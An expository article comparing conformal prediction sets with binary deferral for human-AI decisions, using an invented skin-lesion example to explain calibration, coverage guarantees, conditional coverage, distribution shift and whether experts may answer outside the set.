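# Conformal prediction sets as an alternative to binary deferral

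## Passing a case on, or passing on a shortlist

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into a fixed list of categories, or labels. A hospital might use one to diagnose skin lesions from photographs, and a conservation group might use one to identify species in camera-trap pictures. Most modern classifiers compute a probability for every label and report the most probable one. In some cases even the highest probability is low, and the system's designer has to decide what should happen then.

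A model can defer, passing the whole case to a person without offering an answer. It can instead give the person a prediction set, a list of the labels that remain plausible for that case, to use in reaching a decision. The list is short when the model's probabilities clearly favor one label and longer when they do not. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out in 2005, is the standard way to build such lists with a coverage the designer picks beforehand. Coverage is the share of cases in which the list contains the true label, for instance 90%.

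### How deferral works

Deferral grew out of work on classifiers that may refuse to answer, which the engineer C. K. Chow began in the 1950s. In the simplest version, a right answer has no penalty, a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, and a refusal has a fixed penalty R between 0 and 1. If the most probable label has probability p, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so refusing is better whenever p is below 1 − R. A refusal penalty of 0.2 therefore gives a confidence cut-off of 0.8. Handing low-confidence cases to a person is still the simplest way to divide work between model and human, as *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) notes.

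A fixed penalty for refusing a case does not depend on who receives it. But the expert may find the same cases hard as the model does, as Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues point out in *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (2026). Madras and colleagues had already proposed a remedy, "learning to defer", in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). They replaced the fixed penalty with the errors of the actual decision-maker, so the loss on each case is the model's if the model answers and the person's if the person does. Training then minimises the system's total loss. Mozannar and Sontag turned this into a practical training procedure in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). Their procedure uses samples of an expert's past decisions to learn a classifier and a "rejector" that picks who answers.

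A learned rule of this kind chooses better cases to hand over, but the person still gets no help from the model in labelling them. In plain deferral, the model and the person predict independently, and the person starts from the full list of labels. Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, object that this leaves people to resolve the hard cases "completely unassisted".

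### Three skin lesions

An invented example illustrates the loss. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of skin lesions into five diagnoses: common mole, melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer), seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless warty growth), basal cell carcinoma (a slow-growing cancer) and dermatofibroma (a harmless firm nodule). The model computes these probabilities for three photographs.

| Case | Mole | Melanoma | Seborrhoeic keratosis | Basal cell carcinoma | Dermatofibroma |
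|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Assume for now that the probabilities are accurate, so that diagnoses given a probability of 0.31 are correct 31% of the time. With a cut-off of 0.8, the model answers "mole" for case A, with an 8% risk of error, and hands over cases B and C.

Deferral gives the dermatologist the same message about both photographs, although the model's output for them was quite different. In case B, mole and melanoma together hold 0.79 of the probability and the last two diagnoses share only 0.09, so the model has nearly ruled those two out. In case C, four diagnoses each have a probability between 0.18 and 0.27, so the output does little to narrow the diagnosis. Lowering the cut-off to 0.45 would not convey this difference either, because the model would then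 answer "mole" for case B. That answer would be wrong 52% of the time, and more than half of those errors would be melanomas.

Learning to defer has the same problem. If the dermatologist is right on 60% of lesions like B, the rule defers B to them, because 0.60 is higher than the model's 0.48. If the dermatologist is right on only 40%, the model answers. Either way, the system uses only one party's knowledge. Suppose instead that the dermatologist receives the two leading diagnoses and picks the right one 85% of the time when the truth is among them. The truth is among them with probability 0.79, so the chance of a right answer is 0.79 × 0.85, or about 0.67, which is better than either could do alone. The 85% is made up, and it would take experiments to find out whether real people get such a benefit from a shortlist.

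### Is the discarded information worth passing on?

Some recent work on deferral sends information along with the case. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, observe that the standard formulation treats the information available to each expert as fixed. Their version chooses an expert and a source of advice together, and adds a penalty for each. The value of advice depends on which expert receives it, so an expert who does worse unaided can become the right one to ask if advice cuts that expert's errors by enough to outweigh the penalty.

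Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, estimated how much such an option might help. They used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance, and trained a router to choose among three actions: let the model answer, ask an unaided radiologist, or ask a radiologist who also sees the AI's guidance. The best router with all three options reached 97.5% accuracy and sent 38% of cases to a human. Plain deferral reached 92.0%, no better than the model alone, and radiologists who always had the guidance reached 92.3%. The guidance therefore added little accuracy unless the router chose when to provide it.

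The size of that gain calls for some caution, because no fixed group of radiologists had read all the images and Sun and colleagues had to pool the readings of up to ten into one composite reader. A router given only the disease in question did as well as any that was also given the image, which suggests that the system learned which reader to trust for each disease and not much about individual patients. The guidance was also not a prediction set.

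In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi and colleagues varied the message people received when a model deferred. They found that telling people the model had deferred, while hiding its prediction, could significantly improve their performance. This is evidence against showing a doubtful prediction, but less clearly against showing a shortlist. For a lesion like B, a single label would be wrong more often than right, while a list of the two leading diagnoses would omit the correct one about one time in five.

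The bare message "you decide" also affects how people perform. Simulations of deferral usually assume that a person who receives a case performs as they would without a model. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have any combination of three causes, and the model gave a separate prediction for each. The clinicians first worked without the model. Then one group saw every prediction, including the wrong ones. The other group saw a notice that the model defers in place of the wrong predictions and a few right ones.

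On those same decisions, clinicians were right 62% of the time when working alone, 50% when shown wrong predictions, and 55% when shown the notice. The difference between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant. But the kind of error did change significantly, with clinicians failing to give a needed treatment in 42% of instances after a notice, compared with 31% without a model. Jabbour and colleagues suspect that some clinicians took the missing prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, even though everyone in that group had first confirmed that it did not mean this. Because the model withheld predictions for some diseases while giving them for others, the result may not apply when the whole case is handed over. It does undercut the idea that experts simply decide a deferred case as they would have without a model.

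### The set as a middle course

Rejecting some classes rather than the whole case is an older idea than most of this literature. Ha (1997), in *Comparison of class-selective rejection rules for OCR*, studied classifiers of handwritten digits that reject only the classes unlikely to have produced the image. The best rule keeps every class whose probability exceeds a threshold, or the most probable class if none does. No other rule leaves out the true class less often for the same average number of classes kept.

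With a threshold of 0.15, picked by hand, the rule gives the following for the three lesions:

- Case A: mole.
- Case B: mole, melanoma.
- Case C: mole, melanoma, seborrhoeic keratosis, basal cell carcinoma.

Conformal prediction replaces the hand-picked threshold with one computed from labelled cases, so that coverage meets a target.

A set with exactly one label, a singleton, is much like the model deciding, while a set of all five diagnoses is much like deferral, since it excludes nothing. *Set-valued classification* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2021) treats a classifier that may refuse as a special case of one that outputs sets, where an answer corresponds to a singleton and a refusal to a set that is empty or holds more than one label. It adds that sets allow a more flexible way to express "I do not know". *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and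 colleagues, 2022) notes that for some classifiers and some data, the optimal set system and the optimal deferral policy coincide, because the best sets contain either one label or all of them. Deferral can therefore be seen as a set system restricted to lists of one or five labels, which is a disadvantage in cases like Lesion B.

The two approaches differ in who has to look at the case. Under deferral, the model classifies case A and no dermatologist needs to see it. In the design of Straitouri and colleagues, a person handles every case but must pick a label from the set, so when the set holds only one label, as in case A, the dermatologist can only enter "mole". If a design lets the person answer outside the set, the final choice is theirs even then. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) calls the human in this line of work "the end decision-maker",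 but if the person must choose from the set, this is true only when the set holds more than one label. A clinic that mainly wants its doctors to open fewer photographs will get that from deferral but not from sets alone, although some systems combine the two. Deferral loses this advantage where a doctor must sign off every diagnosis anyway.

Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016), call the two designs "fundamentally different frameworks" because they control different quantities. A deferral rule balances mistakes on the cases the model answers against the penalty for handing over the rest. A conformal set method limits how often the true answer may fall outside the list, then tries to keep the list short. A coverage of 90% therefore does not predict how often the final decision will be right, which depends on what the expert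 does with the list. As Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues put it in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), research on deferral optimises who decides each case, whereas work on sets as advice studies how people use the model's output.

### Two ways a set can fail the expert

A prediction set can omit the correct label. The two-label set for lesion B leaves out the right diagnosis 21% of the time, and a dermatologist who trusts it will then choose between two wrong answers. Deferral cannot cause this kind of error because it never removes a label from consideration. According to Straitouri and colleagues, the omission rate determines how often the system misleads the expert.

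A set can also be too long to help. The set for lesion C contains four of the five possible diagnoses, which gives the dermatologist little more information than deferral would. The problem grows with the number of labels. In *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) built conformal sets for a benchmark of small photographs in 100 categories, using a classifier that was right about 65% of the time. For one image in five, the set held more than 15 labels. Reading 15 labels may take longer than naming the object in the picture, and in medicine, a list of that many diagnoses does little to narrow down the tests a patient needs.

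Adding diagnoses to a list makes it less likely to omit the correct one, but also less useful. A list of all five always includes the correct diagnosis but rules nothing out. Cutting the list for lesion C from four diagnoses to the two most probable would make it quick to use, but it would then omit the correct diagnosis 48% of the time.

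## Building the sets and reading the coverage guarantee

If a model's probabilities were accurate, a designer could build a list with 90% coverage by adding labels, from the most probable down, until their probabilities totalled at least 0.9. But neural networks' probabilities are often inaccurate. A network produces them by rescaling the outputs of its last layer to lie between 0 and 1. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this rescaling does nothing to make the numbers match how often each label is right. Conformal prediction uses the probabilities only as a rough guide to how well each label fits a case, and uses labelled cases to determine how long the list has to be.

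### From labelled cases to a threshold

The usual method is split conformal prediction, which takes its name from splitting the labelled data into one part for training the model and another for calibrating the sets. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the following steps:

1. Set aside a calibration set of n labelled cases that play no part in training.
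2. Compute a nonconformity score for each of these cases. This is a number that is larger the worse a label fits the case according to the model. The plainest choice is 1 minus the model's probability for the true label.
3. Choose α, the miscoverage rate, which is the share of cases in which the set may miss the true label. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.
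4. For a new case, compute the score of every possible label, and put into the set each label that scores no higher than the threshold.

Suppose a clinic has 19 lesion photographs with confirmed diagnoses and wants 90% coverage (α = 0.1). Since (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, the threshold is the 18th-smallest score, which we take to be 0.83. The set then includes every diagnosis for which 1 minus its probability is at most 0.83, so its probability must be at least 0.17. Lesions A, B and C still get sets of one, two and four diagnoses, as they did with the hand-picked cut-off of 0.15, but the clinic now has evidence about how often such sets contain the right answer.

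The calibration cases have to be new to the model. Models usually fit their training cases better than new ones, so scores from training cases would make the threshold too low. The clinic also should not use the calibration set to choose between two models, because the better model's lead may be partly due to luck on those cases. The training data, however, can come from anywhere. Hullman and colleagues note that the method does not restrict how the training set relates to the calibration set, so a hospital can buy a model trained elsewhere and calibrate it on its own patients.

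The n + 1 in the formula accounts for the new case. With ten calibration cases and a 90% target, the formula gives 11 × 0.9 = 9.9, which rounds up to the tenth-smallest score. A new case falls within that threshold 10 times in 11, or 91% of the time. The ninth-smallest score would cover nine of the ten calibration cases, but it would cover a new case only 9 times in 11, or 82% of the time. With fewer than nine calibration cases, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of scores available. The convention is to set the threshold at infinity, so that every set contains every label. A 95% target needs at least 19 calibration cases to avoid this, and a 99% target needs at least 99.

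Full conformal prediction, an older and more general method, uses all the data for both training and calibration. For each candidate label, it adds the new case to the data with that label, retrains the model and checks whether the new case's score is out of line with the others. But with five possible diagnoses, the clinic would have to retrain its model five times for every patient, whereas the split method trains it only once.

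### Why the sets reach their target

The proof assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a fixed pool of patients.

The 19 calibration scores and the score of the new patient's true diagnosis make 20 scores in total. The clinic cannot compute the new score because it does not know the diagnosis, but the argument only requires that the score exists. We also assume that no two scores are equal. Since the model and the scoring formula were fixed beforehand, the 20 scores are exchangeable too, so the new one is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 (the smallest) to 20.

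If the new score has rank 18 or below, at most 17 calibration scores are smaller than it. It is therefore below the threshold, which is the 18th-smallest calibration score, and the set includes the true diagnosis. If the new score has rank 19 or 20, at least 18 calibration scores are smaller, so it exceeds the threshold and the set excludes the true diagnosis. The 20 ranks are equally likely, so the set contains the true diagnosis with probability 18/20, or 90%.

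For any n, the same reasoning gives a coverage of k/(n + 1), where k is the rank that the formula picks. Rounding up ensures that this is at least 1 − α, and adds less than 1/(n + 1). The result is

1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The lower bound holds even when scores tie, but the upper bound can fail. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) therefore adds a term to the upper bound for the probability that the new score equals one of the calibration scores. For example, if a model gives all five diagnoses a probability of 0.2 for every photograph, every score is 0.8 and so is the threshold. Every diagnosis then enters every set, and coverage is 100% whatever the target. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) recommends adding a little random noise to the scores to break ties.

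The proof doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. A bad model reaches the same coverage as a good one, but with larger sets. Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme case in which the scores are pure noise, so the sets are random selections of labels, large enough to contain the true one at the required rate. With five possible diagnoses and a target of 90%, each set would contain 4.5 of them on average. High coverage is therefore not evidence that a model is useful, and anyone comparing two systems with the same target has to look at the size of their sets.

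### How many calibration cases are enough?

The 90% in the rank argument is an average over two random draws, the calibration set and the new patient. A clinic usually calibrates once and then applies the same threshold to thousands of patients. Coverage for those patients depends on that particular threshold and may be above or below 90%.

Coverage is the percentage of future cases whose true-label scores fall below the threshold. If 94% of them fall below 0.83, coverage is 94%. A clinic with a different set of 19 photographs would have had a different threshold and a different coverage. We can calculate how much coverage varies by converting each calibration score into its percentile among future scores. If the cases are independent draws from one population and scores do not tie, these percentiles are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Coverage is the k-th smallest of them,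 so it follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution.

For a target of 90%, the coverage obtained with a random calibration set of 19 cases follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution, which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. With 999 cases, the distribution is Beta(900, 100), which has the same mean and a standard deviation of about 0.9 points.

| Calibration cases | Distribution of coverage | Mean | Standard deviation | Calibration sets that give less than 85% coverage |
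|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Beta(10, 1) | 90.9% | 8.3 points | 20% |
| 19 | Beta(18, 2) | 90% | 6.5 points | 20% |
| 99 | Beta(90, 10) | 90% | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 999 | Beta(900, 100) | 90% | 0.9 points | almost none |

The spread in coverage shrinks with the square root of the number of calibration cases, so halving it takes about four times as many. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 cases, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%.

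Medical projects often have small calibration sets. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, December 2025) argues that the usual statement of the theorem encourages people to use sets that are too small, because they read that the guarantee holds for any size and conclude that size does not matter. But the theorem describes an average that a clinic would see only if it kept recalibrating with fresh cases, which Kladny and colleagues consider infeasible in clinical practice.

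An experiment on microscope images of colon tissue shows how coverage can fall short when the calibration set is small. The researchers trained a model on 10,000 images to recognize nine tissue types. They then calibrated it many times with small, separate sets and measured the coverage of each threshold on other images. The target was 90%. With ten calibration images, average coverage was above the target, as it should be, but 19% of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85%. These shortfalls disappeared only when the sets reached 200 images.

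The 19% almost exactly matches the Beta distribution's prediction, so the experiment confirms the mathematics. The criticism is about how people apply it, and it is persuasive. A hospital that calibrates on ten patients has roughly a one-in-five chance of working for months with a threshold that misses more than 15% of diagnoses, and it could not tell this from the sets themselves.

A clinic can guard against an unlucky calibration set by setting a stricter coverage target. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe how to choose the target so that coverage reaches 90% with a chosen probability, not merely on average. With 999 calibration cases, a target slightly above 91% lets the clinic be 90% sure of at least 90% coverage. With 19 cases, no finite threshold is enough, because even the largest score gives less than 90% coverage with probability 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. The clinic needs at least 22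 cases, and with 22 it would have to use the largest score as its threshold, which gives average coverage of about 96% and longer prediction sets. Kladny and colleagues judge that such guarantees become useful only with very large calibration sets, but this example suggests that smaller ones can also support them if the clinic accepts longer prediction sets.

Chance also affects any later check of the system. If a clinic calibrates on 999 cases and then measures coverage on 100 new ones, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, nearly all of it due to the small number of new cases, so a result of 87% would not indicate a fault.

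### Ninety percent of which patients?

The conformal guarantee is for marginal coverage, which is averaged over all cases. Even a threshold with exactly 90% coverage therefore does not give each patient a 90% chance that their set contains the true label. Coverage within a particular group of cases, or for one particular case, is called conditional coverage.

If the probabilities are accurate, the sets contain the true diagnosis for 92% of lesions like A, 79% of lesions like B and 91% of lesions like C. If eight lesions in ten are like A, one is like B and one is like C, marginal coverage is 0.8 × 92% + 0.1 × 79% + 0.1 × 91% = 90.6%. The clinic meets its target, although coverage for lesions like B is well below it.

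Gaps in coverage can be far larger. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to one group and 10% to another. If the sets always contain the truth for the larger group and never for the smaller one, their marginal coverage is still 90%. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) describes the same situation with 90% of cases easy to diagnose and 10% hard, so the sets would fail on the hard cases, where a doctor wants help.

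A milder form of this occurs in real data. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, trained networks to sort skin photographs into seven conditions and calibrated them on 500 images at a time. The networks were right about 78% of the time. Marginal coverage matched the target, but coverage was above the target for common moles and below it for every other condition, including melanoma. Because common moles are frequent and melanomas rare, the extra coverage on moles made up for the missed melanomas in the average, whereas a clinic would want higher coverage for melanomas than for moles.

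Without assumptions about the data, no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual case, and Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. We can take a photograph x unlike any in the calibration set and any diagnosis y. We can then imagine a second world that differs from the real one only in that a tiny fraction ε of patients have exactly the photograph x and the diagnosis y. In that world, patients with photograph x have diagnosis y, so a method with guaranteed conditional coverage must include y in the set for x at least 90% of the time. The probability that the n calibration cases include any of the added patients is at most nε, which can be as small as we like. The calibration data will therefore almost always be the same in both worlds, so the method must include y, whichever diagnosis it is, at least 90% of the time in the real world too.

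By the same reasoning, each of the five diagnoses must enter the set for x with probability at least 0.9, so the set holds at least 4.5 diagnoses on average. The method could do as well by ignoring the photograph and listing all five diagnoses with probability 0.9 and none otherwise.

The proof depends on x practically never recurring, as is true of photographs, so it does not apply to groups that do recur. A clinic can compute a separate threshold for each age group and obtain 90% coverage in each. It can also compute one for each diagnosis, using only the calibration cases with that diagnosis. If melanoma enters a set whenever its score is below the melanoma threshold, the sets for patients who have melanoma will include it at least 90% of the time on average. However, each threshold needs its own calibration cases, and coverage within about two points of the target would take about 1,000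 confirmed melanomas. Mehrtens and colleagues add that a hospital with that many labelled cases might do better to use them to improve the classifier.

The gap between marginal and conditional coverage makes it wrong to tell a patient that a 95% set has a 95% chance of containing their diagnosis. Hullman and colleagues found published medical work that describes conformal sets as "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty. They compare this mistake to the common one of reading a 95% confidence level as the probability that a particular interval contains the true value, when it describes how often the procedure succeeds in the long run.

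Specialists word it this way too. Bellotti and Zhao describe a patient whose set at 95% confidence contains diseases B and D, and write that this means "the disease is either B or D with 95% probability". That would be fair to say of a patient drawn at random, before anyone had looked at the case. Once the doctor has the scan and the set, the probability depends on what they show. For lesion B, the procedure has a coverage of about 90%, but the set "mole, melanoma" has a 79% chance of containing the true diagnosis. A doctor could accurately say that about 19 in 20 of the lists from a well-calibrated 95% system contain the true diagnosis, and that the rate may be lower for patients like this one.

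### Scores that respond to harder cases

The shortfall for lesion B comes partly from the plain score, which uses only the probability of the label being scored. The score for seborrhoeic keratosis is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88 no matter how much of the remaining probability the higher-ranked labels hold. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the plain score gives the smallest sets on average, but tends to cover hard groups of cases too rarely and easy ones too often.

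Adaptive prediction sets (APS) use a cumulative score, which is a label's own probability plus the probabilities of all the labels ranked as more probable. For lesion B, mole scores 0.48, melanoma 0.48 + 0.31 = 0.79 and seborrhoeic keratosis 0.79 + 0.12 = 0.91. As before, the clinic computes this score for the true label of each calibration case, calculates the threshold from those scores, and includes every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

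Suppose the new threshold is 0.92. The two scores then compare as follows:

| Lesion | Plain score: labels in set | Chance of containing the truth | APS: labels in set | Chance of containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 92% | 1 | 92% |
| B | 2 | 79% | 3 | 91% |
| C | 4 | 91% | 4 | 91% |

Lesion B gains a third diagnosis, and its coverage rises to the level of the others. With the same mix of lesions as before, the average set grows from 1.4 labels to 1.5. The improvement assumes that the probabilities are accurate. If they aren't, APS still has the marginal guarantee, since the rank argument works for any score, but coverage may again differ between kinds of case. Mehrtens and colleagues used APS in their skin experiment, and coverage for melanoma still fell short.

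APS can also produce very long sets when there are many labels. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 labels puts a total probability of 0.90 on its top ten and spreads the other 0.10 evenly over the remaining 990. Each of those 990 labels adds only about 0.0001 to the running total. If the threshold is 0.95, the set must include 495 of them, for a total of 505 labels, and the order of those 495 is almost meaningless.

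Regularized adaptive prediction sets (RAPS) add a penalty to a label's cumulative score for each place it falls below a chosen rank. With a penalty of 0.01 for each place after the fifth, the label in tenth place scores 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95, and each further label adds slightly more than 0.01. The designer has to recalibrate with the new scores, which usually raises the threshold. If the new threshold is 1.1, the set for this case stops at 24 labels. The designer also has to choose the penalty and the rank at which it begins, preferably using data outside the calibration set. Coverage still meets the target on average, but a large penalty makes sets more uniform in length, and when all sets are nearly the same length, a set's length no longer indicates how hard the case is.

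Neither score works well when a model is confidently wrong. If a network gives a melanoma a 97% probability of being a mole, the set may well contain only "mole". Kaur and colleagues tested the APS score for this problem on several large image collections, including ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 categories. Among images whose top label was wrong, coverage fell as the network's confidence rose and as the true label ranked lower. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes all of a network's probabilities more or less extreme, did not remove the pattern. These are probably the worst misses for an expert, who cannot tell from a short list that anything is wrong.

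Their remedy sets the threshold for each new case using the network's confidence in its top label and a "trust score". The trust score compares the distance from the new case to the nearest training example of any other label with the distance to the nearest example of the predicted label. When the score is low, the prediction may not fit with similar cases, and the method tends to add labels to the set. The method generally made coverage more even across the image collections. On a collection of clinical photographs of skin conditions, it improved coverage across skin types without using information about patients' skin types. The method is approximate, and the impossibility result still rules out a guarantee for each patient.

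A designer can check for such failures without changing the score. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage separately for short, medium and long sets, and for any groups that matter, then reporting the lowest figure. If single-label sets contain the true label 97% of the time and two-label sets only 80%, the expert should know about the difference, which an overall figure of 90% doesn't show.

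### When new patients differ from the calibration set

All these results assume that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. A different scanner, a different season or a change in a clinic's mix of patients can break this assumption. Blurred or noisy images can also break it if the calibration images were clean.

Mehrtens and colleagues measured how changes in the data affect coverage using CAMELYON17, a collection of microscope slides from five clinics for telling tumour from normal tissue. They trained networks on slides from three of the clinics. Coverage met its target on new images from those clinics but fell below it on images from the other two. It also missed the target when they kept the original clinics and changed only the proportions of tumour and normal tissue. People may easily overlook this kind of shift because each image looks like those in the calibration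 set.

Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage without retraining the network. A hospital that can label 1,000 of its own cases therefore has a simple fix. Many hospitals cannot label that many, and any that did would have to repeat the work after each change.

Weighted conformal prediction can reuse the old calibration cases if the designer knows how the mix of patients has changed. Suppose lesions like B rise from 10% of patients to 40%, and those like A fall from 80% to 50%. With the plain score and a threshold of 0.83, coverage is now 0.5 × 92% + 0.4 × 79% + 0.1 × 91% = 86.7%. The weighted method multiplies the influence of each calibration case by how common such cases are now, divided by how common they were before. Cases like B get a weight of 4, cases like A get 0.625, and cases like C get 1. The threshold is the score below which 90% of the total weight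 lies, with a small allowance for the new case. With a large calibration set, the threshold rises to 0.88. Sets for lesions like B then gain a third diagnosis, and coverage increases to 91.5%.

The repair works only if the chance of each diagnosis for a given photograph is the same as before, so that only the mix of photographs has changed, and if the designer knows the weights or can estimate them well. When the change is in how common each disease is, Mehrtens and colleagues advise resampling or weighting the calibration set to match the new proportions, if these can be found in patient records. Weights cannot help with kinds of images that are missing from the calibration set. They also make the calibration set less informative, since a few cases count for much more than the rest. In the lesion example, 1,000 weighted cases give about as much precision as 500 unweighted ones.

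If conditions drift gradually in an unknown way, the designer can give recent cases more weight, or use only the latest few hundred. Angelopoulos and Bates show that coverage then falls short of the target by at most twice the weighted average distance between each calibration case's distribution and that of the new case, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If that distance is 0.02 for every case in the window, coverage is at least about 86% for a target of 90%. In practice the distances are unknown, so the bound is more useful for choosing weights than for certifying a system.

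Online methods, which Hullman and colleagues describe as a separate line of work, adjust the threshold in response to recent misses. One of the earliest, proposed by Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès in 2021, changes the working value of α after every case. With a coverage target of 90% and a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers α by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger, and a hit raises it by 0.001, which makes them smaller. These changes balance when one case in ten is a miss, and in the long run the miss rate approaches 10% however the data change.

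This guarantee does not require exchangeability, but it holds only on average over time. After a sudden change, a run of sets that miss the true label can be followed by a run of overly large sets, and long-run coverage will still match the target. The method also needs the true label soon after each case. Dermatologists mostly biopsy lesions they find suspicious, so a clinic that adjusts its threshold only on confirmed diagnoses would correct its coverage for suspicious lesions and learn little about the others.

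## Whether the expert may answer outside the set

Calibration controls how often a set omits the true label. How an omission affects the final decision depends on a separate rule about whether the expert may choose a label outside the set. Under strict use, the expert must choose from the set, while under lenient use, the expert sees the set but may choose any label.

The dermatologist's accuracy of about 0.67 on lesions like B, choosing from "mole, melanoma", assumes strict use. They therefore get every case wrong in which the set omits the true diagnosis, even when they easily recognize a basal cell carcinoma. Under lenient use, they might find the right diagnosis in a third of the 21% of cases that the set misses, which would add 0.07 to their accuracy. But they can also reject a set that contains the right diagnosis. If they do so in one in ten of the cases where they would otherwise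 have picked that diagnosis, they lose 0.067, which is almost all of the gain.

### Why bind an expert?

Straitouri and colleagues proposed strict use in 2022 to spare experts a judgement that people often make badly. When a model offers a single label as advice, the expert has to decide when to trust it, and an expert who trusts it in the wrong cases may do worse than with no advice. An expert who is free to ignore a prediction set faces the same decision. Under strict use, the expert only has to choose among the listed labels, and the designer controls, through α, how often the set omits the correct label and so makes a right answer impossible.

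That control limits accuracy, which under strict use can never exceed coverage. An expert who must choose from sets with 90% coverage will be wrong at least 10% of the time, however good they are. Straitouri and colleagues also argue that people facing many options narrow them down before choosing, so the system does the first step for them. This is a good reason to show a shortlist, but it applies equally when the shortlist is optional.

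*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) defends the restriction by comparing it to aviation, where automated systems stop pilots from taking certain actions. The analogy is loose because those systems block actions that their designers consider unsafe, whereas a set with 90% coverage blocks the right answer in one case out of ten. A doctor who recognizes a carcinoma but can enter only "mole" or "melanoma" has to record a diagnosis they believe is false.

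### An experiment with 2,751 people

*Designing Decision Support Systems using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) tested whether lenient users gain more from omissions than they lose elsewhere. The study used 1,200 photographs of animals, vehicles and everyday objects in 16 categories, with enough visual noise that people often misread them. The classifier, which used a 2014 network design called VGG-19, was right on 84.8% of the images, while people working alone were right on 76.0%.

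The researchers calibrated the classifier on 120 of the images and worked out every set that any value of α could produce for each image. This is feasible because raising α only removes labels from the bottom of the model's ranking, so an image has at most 16 nonempty sets. They then collected 194,407 answers to multiple-choice questions from 2,751 online workers. In the strict version, the options were the labels in the set. The lenient version added the option "Other", which let participants pick a category outside the set. Since the questions covered every pairing of image and set, the researchers could calculate accuracy at each α from real answers, and they used the same data to search for the best α.

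Strict use gave higher accuracy at all competitive α values. At the best setting, strict users were more accurate than the classifier (84.8%) and much more accurate than people alone (76.0%), though they stayed below 90%. Accuracies on the researchers' graph range from about 75% to 90%, so the choice of rule changed accuracy by percentage points but did not determine whether the sets worked at all. The two versions' results converge at high α, where most sets are empty and participants choose freely in both.

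To explain the result, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez counted how often lenient users found the true label when the set omitted it, and how often they chose a label outside a set that contained the true one. The second was consistently more common. This count somewhat overstates the harm of leniency, since participants who answered outside a set containing the true label might still have picked a wrong label from it under strict use. Comparing accuracies avoids this problem and also favors strict use.

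Part of the explanation is that, at 90% coverage, nine sets contain the true label for every one that omits it, so people have nine times as many chances to lose by leaving the set as to gain. A non-empty set always contains the classifier's top label, so it can omit the true label only when the top label is wrong, which happened on 15.2% of the images. Strict use could therefore force errors on at most 15.2% of the images, whatever the value of α. Many of those images were probably hard for people too, which would have limited how many they could label correctly by leaving the set.

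### When the expert knows more than the model

The participants in this study saw only the photograph that the classifier saw. A dermatologist can also feel the lesion, ask whether it has changed, and look at the rest of the patient's skin. Someone with this information should more often identify the correct label when the set omits it, and should have better reasons for answering outside the set.

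How much better the expert has to be depends on coverage. Let c be the coverage, r the share of omitted labels that the expert finds under lenient use, and l the share of covered cases that the expert would have got right from the set but loses by answering outside it. Lenient use gives higher accuracy when

(1 − c) × r > c × l.

The table shows the largest loss rate l that an expert can have before lenient use becomes the worse rule.

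| Coverage | Expert finds 30% of omitted labels | Expert finds 60% | Expert finds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.5% | 15% | 22.5% |
| 90% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 10% |
| 95% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 4.7% |

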